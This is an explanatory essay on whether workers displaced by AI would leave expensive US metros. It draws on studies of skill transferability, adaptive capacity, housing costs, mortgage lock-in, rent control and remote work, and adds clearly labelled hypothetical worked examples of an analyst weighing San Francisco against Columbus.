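Skill transferability is how well a displaced worker's skills fit other occupations. Economists usually measure it with O*NET, a federal database that rates how much each occupation needs each of 35 skills, such as mathematics or active listening.

Macaluso (2023), in *Skill Remoteness and Post-Layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, combined these ratings with the mix of jobs in each metro:

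> Skill distance between two jobs = average difference in the level of each skill they need
>
> Skill remoteness of a job in a city = Σ (share of local workers in occupation k) × (skill distance to occupation k)

A job is skill-remote if most other jobs nearby need different skills. Hansbrough (2024), in *Skill Mismatch, Layoffs, and Bouncing Back*, gives the example of an economist, who shares more skills with other workers on Wall Street than with workers in rural Iowa.

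The two invented metros from earlier, the office city of Bayview and the factory town of Millford, show how the measure works for a programmer. The distances are invented too:

| | Distance from a programmer's skills | Share of jobs in Bayview | Share of jobs in Millford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers and analysts | 0.5 | 12% | 2% |
| Other office, sales and teaching jobs | 1.5 | 45% | 38% |
| Hands-on jobs | 2.5 | 43% | 60% |
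| **Programmer's skill remoteness** | | **1.81** | **2.08** |

If AI eliminated half of the programming and analyst jobs in Bayview, the programmer's remoteness there would rise to about 1.89, but Bayview would still be a better match than Millford.

Macaluso followed 2,009 Americans who were laid off between 1994 and 2014. Some had lost jobs that were more "skill-remote" than the local median, meaning that the skills they used were less like those used in other local jobs. Over the next four years, these workers earned about $10,100 less (roughly five months of a typical worker's pay) than similar workers whose jobs were less remote. They worked about as many hours as the others, but for lower wages. After four years, 63% of them were in a different occupation, compared with 57% of the others.

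Losing a skill-remote job also raised the chance of moving to another metro by 2.1 percentage points. The average chance for all laid-off workers was 4.7%. Movers tended to choose places where their old job was less skill-remote, by 13.7% on average. So some laid-off workers do look for a city where they can use their skills, much as the old theory assumed.

This is less encouraging for workers in San Jose. Computing, engineering and factory production were the most skill-remote kinds of work on average, while management and office work were among the least. The most extreme case was computing work in Elkhart, Indiana, in 2000. A programmer laid off in Elkhart could find a better match in almost any technology hub, but one laid off in San Jose already lives where the match is best, so nearly any move would make it worse. An office clerk's skills fit many jobs in most cities, so a clerk would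 neither lose nor gain much by moving.

Two features of the measure limit its use for studying AI. It counts existing jobs, whether or not anyone is hiring, so it would miss a hiring freeze that hit programmers, testers and data analysts all at once. It also uses about 20 broad groups of occupations, which puts database administrators and statisticians in the same group. In addition, few of the people Macaluso followed were technology workers. A quarter of those followed had worked in production or transportation, and a fifth in office support.

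Specialists accept this risk because specialization is usually worthwhile. Barany and Holzheu (2025) find in French and American data that specialized workers produce more while employed but take longer to find a job. A programmer who spent ten years mastering one company's payment software made a sensible choice, but AI could make it turn out badly.

### Who could cope with losing a job

Skills are only part of what helps people through a layoff. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers in an occupation could manage a job loss. It covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the American workforce, and has four parts:

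| Part of the index | How Manning and Aguirre measure it | Correlation with AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | 0.59 |
| Density | Workers per square mile in the metros where people in the occupation work | 0.43 |
| Skill transferability | Similarity to other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | 0.23 |
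| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score | 0.15 |

For skill transferability, they rank occupations on each skill and work activity in O*NET and compare the resulting profiles in pairs:

> Transferability = Σ (jobs in occupation j × expected growth × similarity to j) ÷ Σ (jobs in occupation j × expected growth)

The expected growth figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. The similarity score is a cosine similarity, which compares the mix of skills two jobs need but ignores the overall level required. A job that needs a little of every skill can therefore score as identical to one that needs a lot of every skill, even though moving from the first to the second would be hard.

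Manning and Aguirre then put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations from 0 to 100%. A score of 75% means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than three-quarters of American workers.

The most exposed quarter of the workforce comes to 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers, are in occupations in the bottom quarter. Examples from the two groups have similar exposure but very different scores:

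| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100% | 111,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

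The three clerical occupations in the table account for about five million of the 6.1 million workers. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

These workers hold a smaller share of jobs in the expensive hubs than in the average American metro. Their share is 2.9% in San Jose, 3.1% in Seattle and 3.4% in San Francisco, compared with an average of 3.9%. The highest shares, up to 6.9%, are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and state governments employ many clerks. But the share is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine in ten metros, so the biggest cities still have the largest numbers of these workers.

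Most of the link between exposure and adaptive capacity comes from savings and density, and neither gives people much reason to leave. Savings let a laid-off analyst pay San Francisco rent for longer while looking for local work. Density raises the scores of workers in big cities on the index, but an analyst who moves to Savannah loses that advantage. The index therefore doesn't show that San Jose's workers would cope well by moving.

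Savings don't reliably lead to a better job either. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but didn't noticeably raise their next wage, and another in which nine more weeks of unemployment benefits in Austria raised it by only 0.5%. The kind of job people take seems to matter more. Frank Neffke, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Simon Wiederhold studied Germans who lost jobs between 1975 and 2010, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute. Manning and Aguirre report that people who moved into more demanding work caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less demanding work never did. So an analyst who becomes a receptionist in Ohio may pay less rent but have a permanently lower income.

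Much of the worry about San Jose concerns programmers. Software developers score high, but computer programmers, whom federal statistics count separately, score only moderately among exposed occupations, as do accountants and financial advisers. Manning and Aguirre attribute the moderate scores to specialized skills or an older workforce.

All these scores rest on evidence from ordinary layoffs, in which one employer cuts jobs while others keep hiring. Manning and colleagues say the index is probably most informative when displacement is fairly isolated. They add that if AI hits a cluster of related occupations at once, the number of jobs left may matter more than the worker's own strengths. That would make the index less informative, especially in places like San Jose, where a displaced analyst's nearest alternatives are other jobs that AI can largely do.

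### The forecast that graduates will move to smaller cities

Two labor economists, Scott Abrahams of Louisiana State University and Frank Levy of MIT, think displaced graduates will move anyway. Their paper first appeared as "Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?", and Jayakumar (2024) reproduces the abstract under that title in *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America*. They had renamed it "From San Francisco to Savannah?" by the time they discussed it on the podcast episode *The Geography of GenAI*.

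Abrahams and Levy reason from what happened after 1980, when manufacturing employment declined. In *Rochester and the looming disruption of artificial intelligence*, Morris describes two ways workers adjusted. Some went to college to qualify for office and professional jobs. Others left inland cities in the Northeast and Midwest for the coasts, where New York, Boston and San Francisco were doing well and San Jose was becoming a technology hub.

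Abrahams and Levy predict that graduates displaced by AI will move to smaller, less exposed cities and that demand for four-year degrees will fall. They also think the resulting migration and politics will reduce polarization, provided the government can slow the pace of change.

To find the likely destinations, they looked for metros of more than median size with low AI exposure, many graduates and fairly cheap housing. Graduates tend to prefer living among other graduates, so a town that is merely cheap wouldn't attract them. Twenty-three metros qualified:

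- **Northeast and Midwest:** Rochester, Buffalo, Scranton, Allentown, York, Akron, Dayton, Toledo and Milwaukee.
- **South:** Savannah, Augusta, Greenville, Columbia, Greensboro, Chattanooga, Louisville, Birmingham, Jackson, Little Rock, Baton Rouge, New Orleans, Oklahoma City and Houston.

Abrahams doesn't expect these places to turn into technology hubs. "Baton Rouge is not going to become Silicon Valley," he told the Baton Rouge Business Report in *Will AI take jobs away from Baton Rouge professionals?* He argues that people will move because they can adjust faster than a city's mix of industries, which changes slowly.

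A metro can have low AI exposure because it has few of the jobs a displaced analyst could do. Baton Rouge's main industry is petrochemicals, and many people there work in nursing, other health care and sales. These jobs may be safer from AI, but that helps people who already work in Baton Rouge much more than newcomers without the right skills. A San Francisco analyst would have to retrain to become a nurse, and could do so without leaving California.

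People who left the Midwest in the 1980s could go to cities that were adding new kinds of work, but Abrahams and Levy picked their metros largely for what AI is unlikely to take away. The Star's *How AI could reshape the economic geography of America* reports that they also expect these places to benefit from using AI. More productive businesses might hire more people. But Newmark's model of office markets predicts that two metros on the list, Oklahoma City and Columbia, will have some of the country's largest losses of office jobs.

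Past recoveries also give no clear reason to expect Savannah to fare better than San Francisco. Luisa Gagliardi, Enrico Moretti and Michel Serafinelli studied the loss of manufacturing jobs in 1,993 cities across six countries. According to SSTI, an American organization that promotes regional innovation, they found that cities with more college graduates were more likely to recover. San Francisco and San Jose have far more graduates than most places on the list. Abrahams and Levy also note that the most exposed cities have been among the country's most resilient.

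There is little evidence that the shift has begun. Augusta Business Daily's *Simon Says* mentions Augusta's 3.0% population growth between 2022 and 2023 as a possible early indicator. But AI had displaced very few people by then, so something else must have drawn most of the newcomers. Chattanooga attracted a truck-parking start-up from Miami and a shipping start-up from San Diego, whose founders valued the city's freight companies, investors, educated workers and cheap housing. These business moves don't show that laid-off workers are relocating to find jobs.

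The forecast may still be right about where people would go if they left. It is much less reliable about how many would leave, because a cheap, pleasant city may still have no openings for analysts.

### Why a large city may be the best place to look

Economists have long argued that big cities make it easier for workers and employers to find each other. Moretti and Yi (2024), in *Size Matters*, tested this using data on 423,000 Americans who lost their jobs when about 120,000 companies closed between 2011 and 2017. They defined a job market as one industry in one commuting zone. Abler workers tend to settle in big cities, so a simple comparison of cities could mistake the effect of workers' ability for the effect of city size. To avoid this, they compared workers within the same zone, some from industries that were large there and others from industries that were small.

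The table compares a market at the 90th percentile of size with one at the 10th:

| Effect of starting in the larger market | High school graduates | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new job within a year | +7.3 points | +10.7 points |
| Change in earnings after a year | +7.0% | +19.0% |
| Chance that the new job lasts over a year | +5.0 points | +10.0 points |
| Chance of moving to another zone | −22.4 points | −24.9 points |

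People who lost a job in a large labor market found work sooner than those in smaller markets and had much less need to leave. Graduates gained more in employment and earnings from being in a large market, probably because their skills are more specialized. A janitor can do much the same work for any employer, but a computer scientist who specializes in AI needs an employer that wants that specialty, and San Francisco has more such employers than Chicago. Displaced workers' spouses were also more likely to gain a job in a large market.

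Moretti and Yi explain the effect with a model in which every specialty is a point on a circle:

> Output of a worker and an employer = α − β × (distance between their points)

Here α is what a perfect match would produce and β is how much a mismatch reduces that output. Suppose four employers, evenly spaced around the circle, are hiring in a small city and 40 in a large one. The nearest employer is on average 6.3% of the way around the circle in the small city and 0.6% in the large one. If AI halves the number of employers hiring in both, these distances double to 12.5% and 1.3%. The same national shock worsens matches more in the small city, which gives a specialist another reason to stay in the large one.

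This example leaves out competition for jobs. If every software company in Seattle stops hiring juniors, thousands of people will be after the same few openings. Moretti and Yi describe a large market as insurance against trouble at one's own employer, but they studied closures during an economic expansion, when other companies were hiring. Having many employers nearby doesn't help if they all need fewer programmers.

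Pay also keeps graduates in big cities. Figures for 2010 to 2018 in *Location, Location, Location* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2023) imply that people with a four-year degree earn about 18% more in a commuting zone ten times as large, while people who stopped at high school earn about 7% more. Card, Rothstein and Yi credit David Autor, among others, with drawing attention to this difference in 2019.

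The gap between what graduates and other workers gain from working in a big city has grown over time. Route Fifty's *Job Prospects In Cities Dim For Workers Without College Degrees, Study Finds* (2020) compares wages in the most and least urban areas. For workers without degrees, the urban wage advantage fell from about 50 percentage points in 1990 to 25 in 2015. For graduates, it rose from 40% in 1980 to 55% in 2015. A clerk without a degree therefore gives up less pay by leaving San Francisco than an analyst with one. The urban wage advantage can also shrink for one group of workers while the city remains rich, and this could happen to analysts next.

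However, the advantage is smaller than it looks. Card and colleagues followed the same people from place to place and found that about half of the difference in average pay between commuting zones came from differences between the workers themselves. People in San Jose earn more partly because they would earn more anywhere. The larger pay premium for education in big cities also mostly reflects differences in skill between graduates in different places.

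This could change the calculation for the invented San Francisco analyst, who earned $150,000 and could expect $100,000 in Columbus. If those are the average salaries for analysts in the two cities, and about half of the gap exists because San Francisco's analysts are more capable, this analyst might earn $125,000 in Columbus. With an 80% chance of a job there and $20,000 in housing costs, the expected income after housing is $80,000, compared with $48,000 in San Francisco after the layoff. The gain from moving rises from $12,000 a year to $32,000. Comparing average wages therefore understates how much a good analyst would gain by moving, as long as Columbus still needs analysts.

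The urbanist Richard Florida expects AI to make the biggest cities matter more. In an interview reported in Gioino (2026), *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, he divides work into manual, cognitive and social. He argues that AI is automating the first two and making social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable, and that these skills cluster in places like New York and San Francisco.

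Some job figures fit this account. Film and sound recording lost about 120,000 jobs between August 2022 and August 2026, while performing arts and spectator sports, which need an audience in one place, gained about 67,000. But live events may still have been recovering from the pandemic in 2022, and strikes caused part of the decline in film, so the contrast alone is weak evidence about AI.

Even if Florida is right about New York, that may be little help to an analyst there whom AI has replaced. An analyst who is good with clients might move into sales or management without leaving the city, but one hired to build spreadsheets might not. In Los Angeles, about 41,000 film and television workers left the industry between 2022 and 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many also left Los Angeles.

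## Do high housing costs push workers out or hold them in place?

High rents push out renters who can no longer earn the high local wage. Old low-rate mortgages, capped property taxes and rent control hold other residents in place, since they would lose these benefits by moving. Rents also tend to fall when a city loses jobs, which helps some people stay and lets others move in. An expensive metro could therefore lose many displaced workers and still have about as many residents as before.

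### Who can still gain from living in an expensive place

In 1960, lawyers and janitors could both get ahead by moving from the Deep South to New York. By 2010, only the lawyers could. Ganong and Shoag (2017), in *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, compared pay in the New York area with pay in five southern states:

| Extra pay in the New York area | Lawyers | Janitors |
|---|---|---|
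| 1960, before housing costs | 38% | 84% |
| 1960, after housing costs | 39% | 70% |
| 2010, before housing costs | 46% | 28% |
| 2010, after housing costs | 39% | −7% |

Housing took 21% of a New York lawyer's income and 52% of a janitor's. The same gap between graduates and other workers appeared across the country. In 1960, both groups gained about equally from living in a high-income state, after paying for housing. By 2010, graduates gained three times as much as other workers.

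In the late 1930s, more and less educated workers both moved, on net, toward high-income places. Between 1995 and 2000, graduates still did, but workers without degrees if anything moved away.

The 39% figure for lawyers probably overstates what a particular lawyer would gain, because New York may attract abler lawyers, as the study by Card and colleagues suggests. *Where is Standard of Living the Highest?* (Diamond and Moretti, 2021) compared how much graduates with similar characteristics could consume at local prices, and found that those in expensive cities consumed about as much as those in cheap ones. People with less education consumed less in expensive cities. For those who had not finished high school, the gap between the most and least affordable commuting zones was 20.9%.

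So a San Francisco salary roughly covers San Francisco prices, but a graduate who loses that salary still faces them. Whether they push the graduate out depends on the next job. Suppose a laid-off analyst can find only general office work, which pays $60,000 in San Francisco and leaves $18,000 after $42,000 in rent. If such work pays 28% more in San Francisco than in Columbus, as janitors' work did in New York, the Columbus job pays about $47,000 and leaves $27,000 after $20,000 in rent. An analyst who has to take ordinary work would, like the janitor, do better to leave, while one who finds another analyst job may have no reason to go.

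### Why homes stay full after jobs disappear

Builders can put up a house in months, and it may then stand for a century. In *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2005) argue that this is why cities shrink much more slowly than they grow.

In their model, builders add homes only when homes sell for more than they cost to build, so a boom brings many new people and only a small rise in prices. When homes sell for less than that, nobody builds, but the old homes remain, and people will live in them if they are cheap enough. A slump therefore lowers prices a lot but population only a little at first. The population falls later, as homes wear out and nobody replaces them.

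The two economists tested this on 321 American cities between 1970 and 2000. In shrinking cities, house prices fell 1.8% for each 1% loss of population, while in growing cities they rose only 0.23% for each 1% gain. These are correlations, since prices and population affect each other, but they fit the model. The slow pace of urban decline fits it too. Las Vegas grew by 62% in the 1990s, while the largest loss in any city of at least 100,000 people was 14%, in Hartford, Connecticut. Detroit, Cleveland and six other big cities lost people in every decade from 1950 to 2000 and were still large in 2000.

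Population decline also tends to continue. A city that lost an additional 1% of its people in one decade lost about an additional 1% in the next. Populations later grew more slowly in cities where a larger share of homes sold for less than they cost to build.

In 1980 and 1990, well under a tenth of single-family homes in expensive Los Angeles and San Diego were worth less than it would have cost to build them, compared with two-thirds or more in Flint, Michigan, and Gary, Indiana. Prices in coastal California and Seattle had also risen much faster than their populations, which Glaeser and Gyourko attribute to rules that limit construction. Ganong and Shoag found that in states with strict land-use rules, high incomes raise house prices and bring fewer new building permits than they do in other states.

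As a result, prices in these metros would have to fall a long way before owners abandoned their homes. If a hypothetical house that costs $500,000 to build and sells for $1.2 million lost half its value, it would still sell for $600,000, so the owner would still repair the roof and would rebuild after a fire. An owner in Flint might do neither. Lower prices could stop new projects in San Francisco, because developers also have to pay for land and permits, but cancelling those projects wouldn't empty existing homes.

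### Cheaper rents help people to stay

When falling rents keep people in a place, researchers can easily mistake this for an attachment to it. Notowidigdo tried to separate the two with data on 215 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2000. Like Bound and Holzer, the study predicted local demand for labor from national industry trends. It then compared the response to good and bad shocks of equal size:

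| Effect of each additional 1% change in predicted labor demand | Where demand was growing | Where demand was shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Population | +3.8% | no clear change |
| Rents | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Wages, adjusted for people who stop looking for work | +0.6% | −0.4% |

Population grew a lot after good shocks, but any decline after bad shocks was too small to detect. The estimate for bad shocks has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so population could have fallen moderately. Rents and wages fell after bad shocks about as readily as they rose after good ones.

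High moving costs could also explain why people stayed, so Notowidigdo estimated a model that included moving costs, housing and public benefits together. In the model, a 20% rise in house prices expands the housing stock by about 24%, while a 20% fall shrinks it by only about 7%. This difference is the main reason people of all education levels stay. The estimated moving costs are modest and take a similar share of income for people with and without degrees. They become much larger when the model leaves out housing.

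Public benefits explain most of the remaining gap between the two groups. For each 1% fall in the wages of workers without degrees, spending on food stamps and income support rises by 3.8%. These workers lose less from a slump than the fall in their wages, because cheaper rent and larger benefits make up part of the loss.

A displaced analyst in San Francisco would benefit from lower rents but would get little from programs for the poor because of their savings and recent high salary. By this reasoning, displaced analysts should leave more readily than displaced clerks, even if both dislike moving equally. But everyone in the model rents, whereas actual homeowners lose wealth when prices fall, with nothing to offset the loss.

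AI job losses alone would probably not lower rents very much. In Digital Planet's scenario, San Jose's rate of job loss is 3.7 points above the national rate. If rents fall by 0.9% for each extra point of job loss, San Jose's rents would fall by about 3% compared with rents elsewhere. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from much smaller shocks in mostly cheaper metros, and a national slump could lower rents everywhere.

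### The same homes with different people

When a laid-off programmer gives up an apartment in San Jose, the landlord cuts the rent if necessary and finds another tenant, perhaps a nurse who used to commute two hours from a cheaper town.

The metro's population could even grow. Suppose 20,000 displaced workers move away with their households, which average 1.5 people, and families averaging 2.5 people move into their apartments. The metro loses 30,000 residents and gains 50,000. If couples instead replace groups of roommates, the population falls, though no home is empty.

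This kind of replacement happened in declining industrial cities. Glaeser and Gyourko argue that skilled workers leave first because they value a strong job market most, and that cheap homes then attract people with weaker ties to work. In their data, the cities that lost the most people also did worst at keeping graduates, but this link almost disappeared once they accounted for house prices. Notowidigdo also found that bad shocks reduced the share of graduates, though this result was less robust than his others.

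San Jose would still be expensive if rents fell 10% or 20%, so people moving in would need fairly good incomes. They would be more like the people who now live on the edge of the region than like those who moved into cheap houses in Detroit.

Rents might not fall. If AI companies hire while other employers cut jobs, well-paid newcomers will compete for the same apartments. A laid-off analyst would then face rising rent without a salary. Housing costs would put the most pressure on workers to leave in this case, and it would be hard to tell whether the analyst left because of the layoff or the rent.

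### What ties people to a home

Many owners have a mortgage they could not replace on the same terms. American borrowers can fix their interest rate for up to 30 years, but they usually have to repay the loan when they sell. The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage rose from 2.65% in January 2021 to 7.79% in October 2023. An owner who borrowed in January 2021 and wanted to move in October 2023 would have had to repay the old loan and take out the next one at the higher rate.

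Fonseca and Liu (2024), in *Mortgage Lock-In, Mobility, and Labor Reallocation*, used credit records to measure how much having a mortgage rate below the market rate discourages moving. Each percentage-point drop in an owner's rate relative to the market rate reduced moving by 9% over the whole study period, and by 16% between 2022 and 2024. Fonseca and Liu (2023), in a draft of the same paper, estimated that the average borrower would have needed about $52,000 to give up an existing loan. They also found that when wages rose in counties 50 to 150 miles away, owners with less favorable existing rates became more likely to leave their county, while those with more favorable rates hardly responded.

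Aladangady, Krimmel and Scharlemann (2025) dispute how much mortgage lock-in affects the job market in *Locked In*, a study they began while at the Federal Reserve. People who expect to move soon often don't bother to refinance, so their high-rate loans can appear to have made moving easier. After correcting for this, they still attribute 44% of the fall in borrowers' moves between 2021 and 2022, or about 719,000 moves, to lock-in. But lock-in almost entirely affected local moves and barely reduced moves between metros, perhaps because a better job far away is usually worth more than a low-rate loan.

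Graduates may be a partial exception. *Mobile Foreigners* (Altindag, Nunley and Seals, 2026) studies commuting zones that draw most of their newcomers from areas where homeowners would face a big jump in mortgage payments if they moved. After 2022, a typical difference in this jump between zones reduced the arrival of college-educated homeowners by about 6%. Arrivals of college-educated renters did not change, which is good evidence that mortgages caused the drop. For every 100 graduates who stayed away, employers in the affected zones made about 14 additional H-1B requests for foreign workers.

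A 6% fall is small, and it fits reasonably well with the finding that long moves changed little overall. But most of the people in these studies presumably had jobs. Someone who has just lost a job faces a further obstacle, because a bank is unlikely to approve a new mortgage for a borrower without an income.

Lock-in also limits how far prices fall. Fonseca, Liu and Mabille found in *Unlocking Mortgage Lock-In* that owners who would otherwise have moved to smaller homes stayed in large ones, especially in expensive areas. This offset about a third of the national fall in house prices caused by higher interest rates.

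California owners have a second reason to stay. Proposition 13, which voters passed in 1978, limits how fast the property tax on a home can rise while the same person owns it. The longer someone stays in a place where prices are rising, the more the limit is worth. Wasi and White (2005), in *Property Tax Limitations and Mobility*, found that the limit saved owners in inland cities such as Bakersfield about $110 a year and led them to stay 0.11 years longer. On the coast, it saved owners thousands of dollars a year, and they stayed two to three years longer.

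Between 1970 and 2000, the average stay in California rose by 1.04 years for owners and 0.79 years for renters, relative to other states, according to NBER's *The Lock-in Effect of California's Proposition 13*. Renters pay no property tax directly, so either something else was also slowing moves in California, or there were fewer homes to move to because owners were staying put. The gap for owners was still wide in 2024, when the median owner in Los Angeles had stayed for 19.4 years, compared with 11.8 nationally, according to Redfin's *The Typical U.S. Homeowner Stays Put For 11.8 Years*.

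Rent control gives some renters a similar benefit. In 1994, San Francisco voters extended it to buildings with up to four apartments, but only those built before 1980. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment and found that rent control reduced moving by 20%. According to the 2018 version of the paper, 18% of tenants in slightly newer buildings still lived at the same address five to ten years after the vote. Tenants with rent control were 3.5 percentage points more likely to still live at the same address and 4.5 points more likely to still live in San Francisco. Most of those who stayed in their apartments because of rent control would therefore have left the city without it.

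Landlords responded by converting or rebuilding the affected buildings, which reduced the rental housing in them by 15%. The new and converted homes attracted residents with incomes at least 18% higher, and the loss of rentals probably raised rents for later renters.

A programmer who arrived last year gets little from rent control, because landlords can charge each new tenant the market rent. A tenant's discount grows only if market rents then rise faster than the controlled rent. If layoffs bring market rents down, the discount shrinks, and long-term tenants have less reason to keep their apartments.

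Falling prices can also keep owners from moving. An owner who owes $700,000 on a condo now worth $650,000 needs at least $50,000 in cash to sell it and repay the loan. Early studies disagreed about whether such negative equity keeps people from moving, but more recent ones that Fonseca and Liu review found that it reduces moving, job search and wages. In San Jose, it would mainly affect people who bought near the peak with a small down payment.

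Owners have a much stronger financial reason to stay than renters do. A recent arrival who pays full market rent in San Francisco gives up no special benefit by leaving. A couple who bought there in 1995 may have a small mortgage and a low property tax bill, so they can wait much longer for work.

### A laid-off analyst compares San Francisco with Columbus

The invented analyst from earlier can now compare staying with leaving over the next five years. Every figure here is an assumption, chosen as a round number and not taken from averages for either city:

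| Assumption | San Francisco | Columbus |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay as an analyst | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of the five years in work | 60% | 80% |
| Yearly rent | $42,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of moving ($30,000 over five years) | none | $6,000 a year |
| **Left each year** | **$48,000** | **$54,000** |

The analyst is single, likes both cities equally and has no income between jobs. The example leaves out taxes, which would take more from the higher salary and so favor Columbus. It also leaves out unemployment benefits, which would favor San Francisco because the analyst spends more time out of work there.

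Moving is worth $6,000 a year. The break-even point is the share of time in work that would leave $54,000 in San Francisco too:

> ($54,000 + $42,000) ÷ $150,000 = 64%

An analyst should stay in San Francisco only if they expect to be employed there more than 64% of the time. The choice depends on small differences in job prospects that nobody could judge accurately in the week after a layoff.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

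| Change | Left if staying | Left if moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $48,000 | $54,000 | Move |
| In work 70% of the time in San Francisco | $63,000 | $54,000 | Stay |
| In work 60% of the time in both cities | $48,000 | $34,000 | Stay |
| In work 30% of the time in both cities | $3,000 | $4,000 | Move, barely |
| San Francisco rents fall by 20% | $56,400 | $54,000 | Stay |
| Rent control holds the rent at $30,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 | Stay |

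If AI hurts analysts' job prospects equally in both cities, moving pays only when they expect to be employed less than 32% of the time.

If rents fell 14% in San Francisco and didn't change in Columbus, this analyst would gain nothing by moving. That drop is several times the 3% drop estimated above for San Jose, so AI job losses alone probably wouldn't lower rents enough to keep the analyst in San Francisco.

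Now suppose the analyst owns a condo worth $1 million and owes $700,000 on a 3% mortgage. Interest is $21,000 a year, and taxes, fees and repairs are another $17,000. Assume that selling costs 6% of the price, savings earn 4%, and the condo's value doesn't change. Repaying the loan principal isn't counted as a cost because it adds to the owner's wealth.

| Owner's choice | Left each year |
|---|---|
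| Stay, with the 3% loan | $52,000 |
| Stay, if the loan were at 6.5% | $27,500 |
| Sell, and rent in Columbus | $51,600 |
| Let the condo for $42,000, and rent in Columbus | $53,800 |

The low-rate mortgage is worth $24,500 a year, enough to make selling the condo about as good as not selling, when selling would otherwise be clearly better. But the owner can keep the mortgage and still move by renting out the condo, which comes out slightly ahead even after 10% of the rent goes to an agent and vacancies. A low-rate mortgage therefore discourages selling more than it discourages moving.

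If the condo lost 5% of its value over the five years, staying would cost the owner another $10,000 a year, and an owner who expected the loss would do better to sell at once. The renter would have more reason to stay, because the rent would probably fall too.

The analyst might give up $39,000 a year to live near relatives. That is more than the gap between staying and moving in any of these cases, so having parents in either city could decide whether the analyst moves.

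## What does remote work change?

Remote work lets people leave an expensive city without giving up its higher pay, so some workers AI might have displaced there already moved away during the pandemic. But most people who left city centers stayed in the same metro area, and most jobs still require some days in an office. If AI eliminates remote jobs first, moving to a cheap city will become riskier.

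The earlier comparison of San Francisco and Columbus assumed that the analyst's pay depended on where they lived. The same invented figures show what happens without that link. They add a remote job that pays $120,000, and still spread the $30,000 cost of moving over five years:

| What happens | Home | Left each year |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst commutes to a San Francisco job | San Francisco | $108,000 |
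| The analyst keeps that job and works from Columbus | Columbus | $124,000 |
| The analyst loses the job and looks for local work | San Francisco | $48,000 |
| The analyst loses the job and takes the remote one | San Francisco | $78,000 |
| The analyst moves, then loses the job and looks for local work | Columbus | $54,000 |

Keeping the job while moving to Columbus is worth $16,000 a year to the analyst, which is a reason to leave long before any layoff. After a layoff, a remote job can make moving unnecessary. If the San Francisco employer cuts the job after the analyst has moved, the analyst will be unemployed in Columbus.

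### Most people who left city centers stayed nearby

*The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities* (Ramani and Bloom, 2021) used change-of-address forms to study the 12 largest American metros. Between February 2020 and August 2022, areas within two kilometers of the main business district lost about 9% of their residents on net, after allowing for earlier trends. The metros as a whole lost about 0.75%.

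The two economists also used household address records to see where people went. Of the additional households that left these centers, 58% stayed in the same metro, 38% went to other metros and 4% went to rural areas. New York and San Francisco were partial exceptions because their metro areas as a whole also had noticeable losses.

Hybrid work probably explains why most people stayed close. Someone who goes to an office two or three days a week can put up with a longer commute, but can't commute to San Francisco from Boise. An update, *How working from home reshapes cities* (Ramani, Alcedo and Bloom, 2024), supports this. According to Stanford's summary, *For major US cities, the 'donut effect' persists* (SIEPR), city centers had lost 8% of their residents, the loss was no longer growing, and people had typically moved no more than 10 to 15 miles.

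A programmer who moved from downtown San Francisco to a suburb still depends on the same employers. If laid off, that programmer would face much the same choice about leaving the region as before the move, though perhaps with a cheaper home.

### Who moved to another metro

Fully remote workers can move farther away. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Work from Home and Migration* that they are 40% to 50% more likely to change metros than similar commuters. Between 2021 and 2024, about 4.4% of remote workers moved to another metro each year, compared with 2.8% of commuters.

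People who like to move might simply choose remote jobs, so the economists also surveyed workers in 2022 and 2023 about where and how they had worked before the pandemic:

| Before the pandemic | When surveyed | Moved to another metro |
|---|---|---|
| Commuted | Commuted | 5.1% |
| Commuted | Fully remote | 8.6% |
| Fully remote | Fully remote | 8.8% |

Some of the people who switched may have already planned to move and asked to work remotely for that reason. Bick and colleagues therefore looked at people whose employer had changed its remote-work rules for them and their coworkers, since one person's wish to move is unlikely to change a company's policy. They estimate that switching to remote work raised the chance of moving by 7 to 9 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but it is good evidence that remote work caused some of the moves.

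Migration between metros averaged 12% more in 2021 to 2024 than in 2019, and the growth of remote work accounts for about half of the increase. Remote work grew most in expensive places. The share of workers who were fully remote rose by 21 points in the San Francisco area and by 3 points in Bakersfield. For every 10 points more that the share rose in a metro, net migration was about 0.4 points a year lower. For San Francisco, this would mean an additional net loss of roughly 0.8% a year, although a correlation across metros can't show how much of that loss remote work caused.

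High earners' reasons for moving changed the most. Haslag and Weagley (2023), in *From L.A. to Boise*, studied about 360,000 moves between states by customers of one large moving company from 2017 to 2021. About a quarter of the customers answered a survey. The table shows how the share giving each reason changed after the pandemic began, in percentage points:

| Reason for moving | Income under $50,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
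|---|---|---|
| Job | −2.8 | −13.8 |
| Family | −1.1 | +7.1 |
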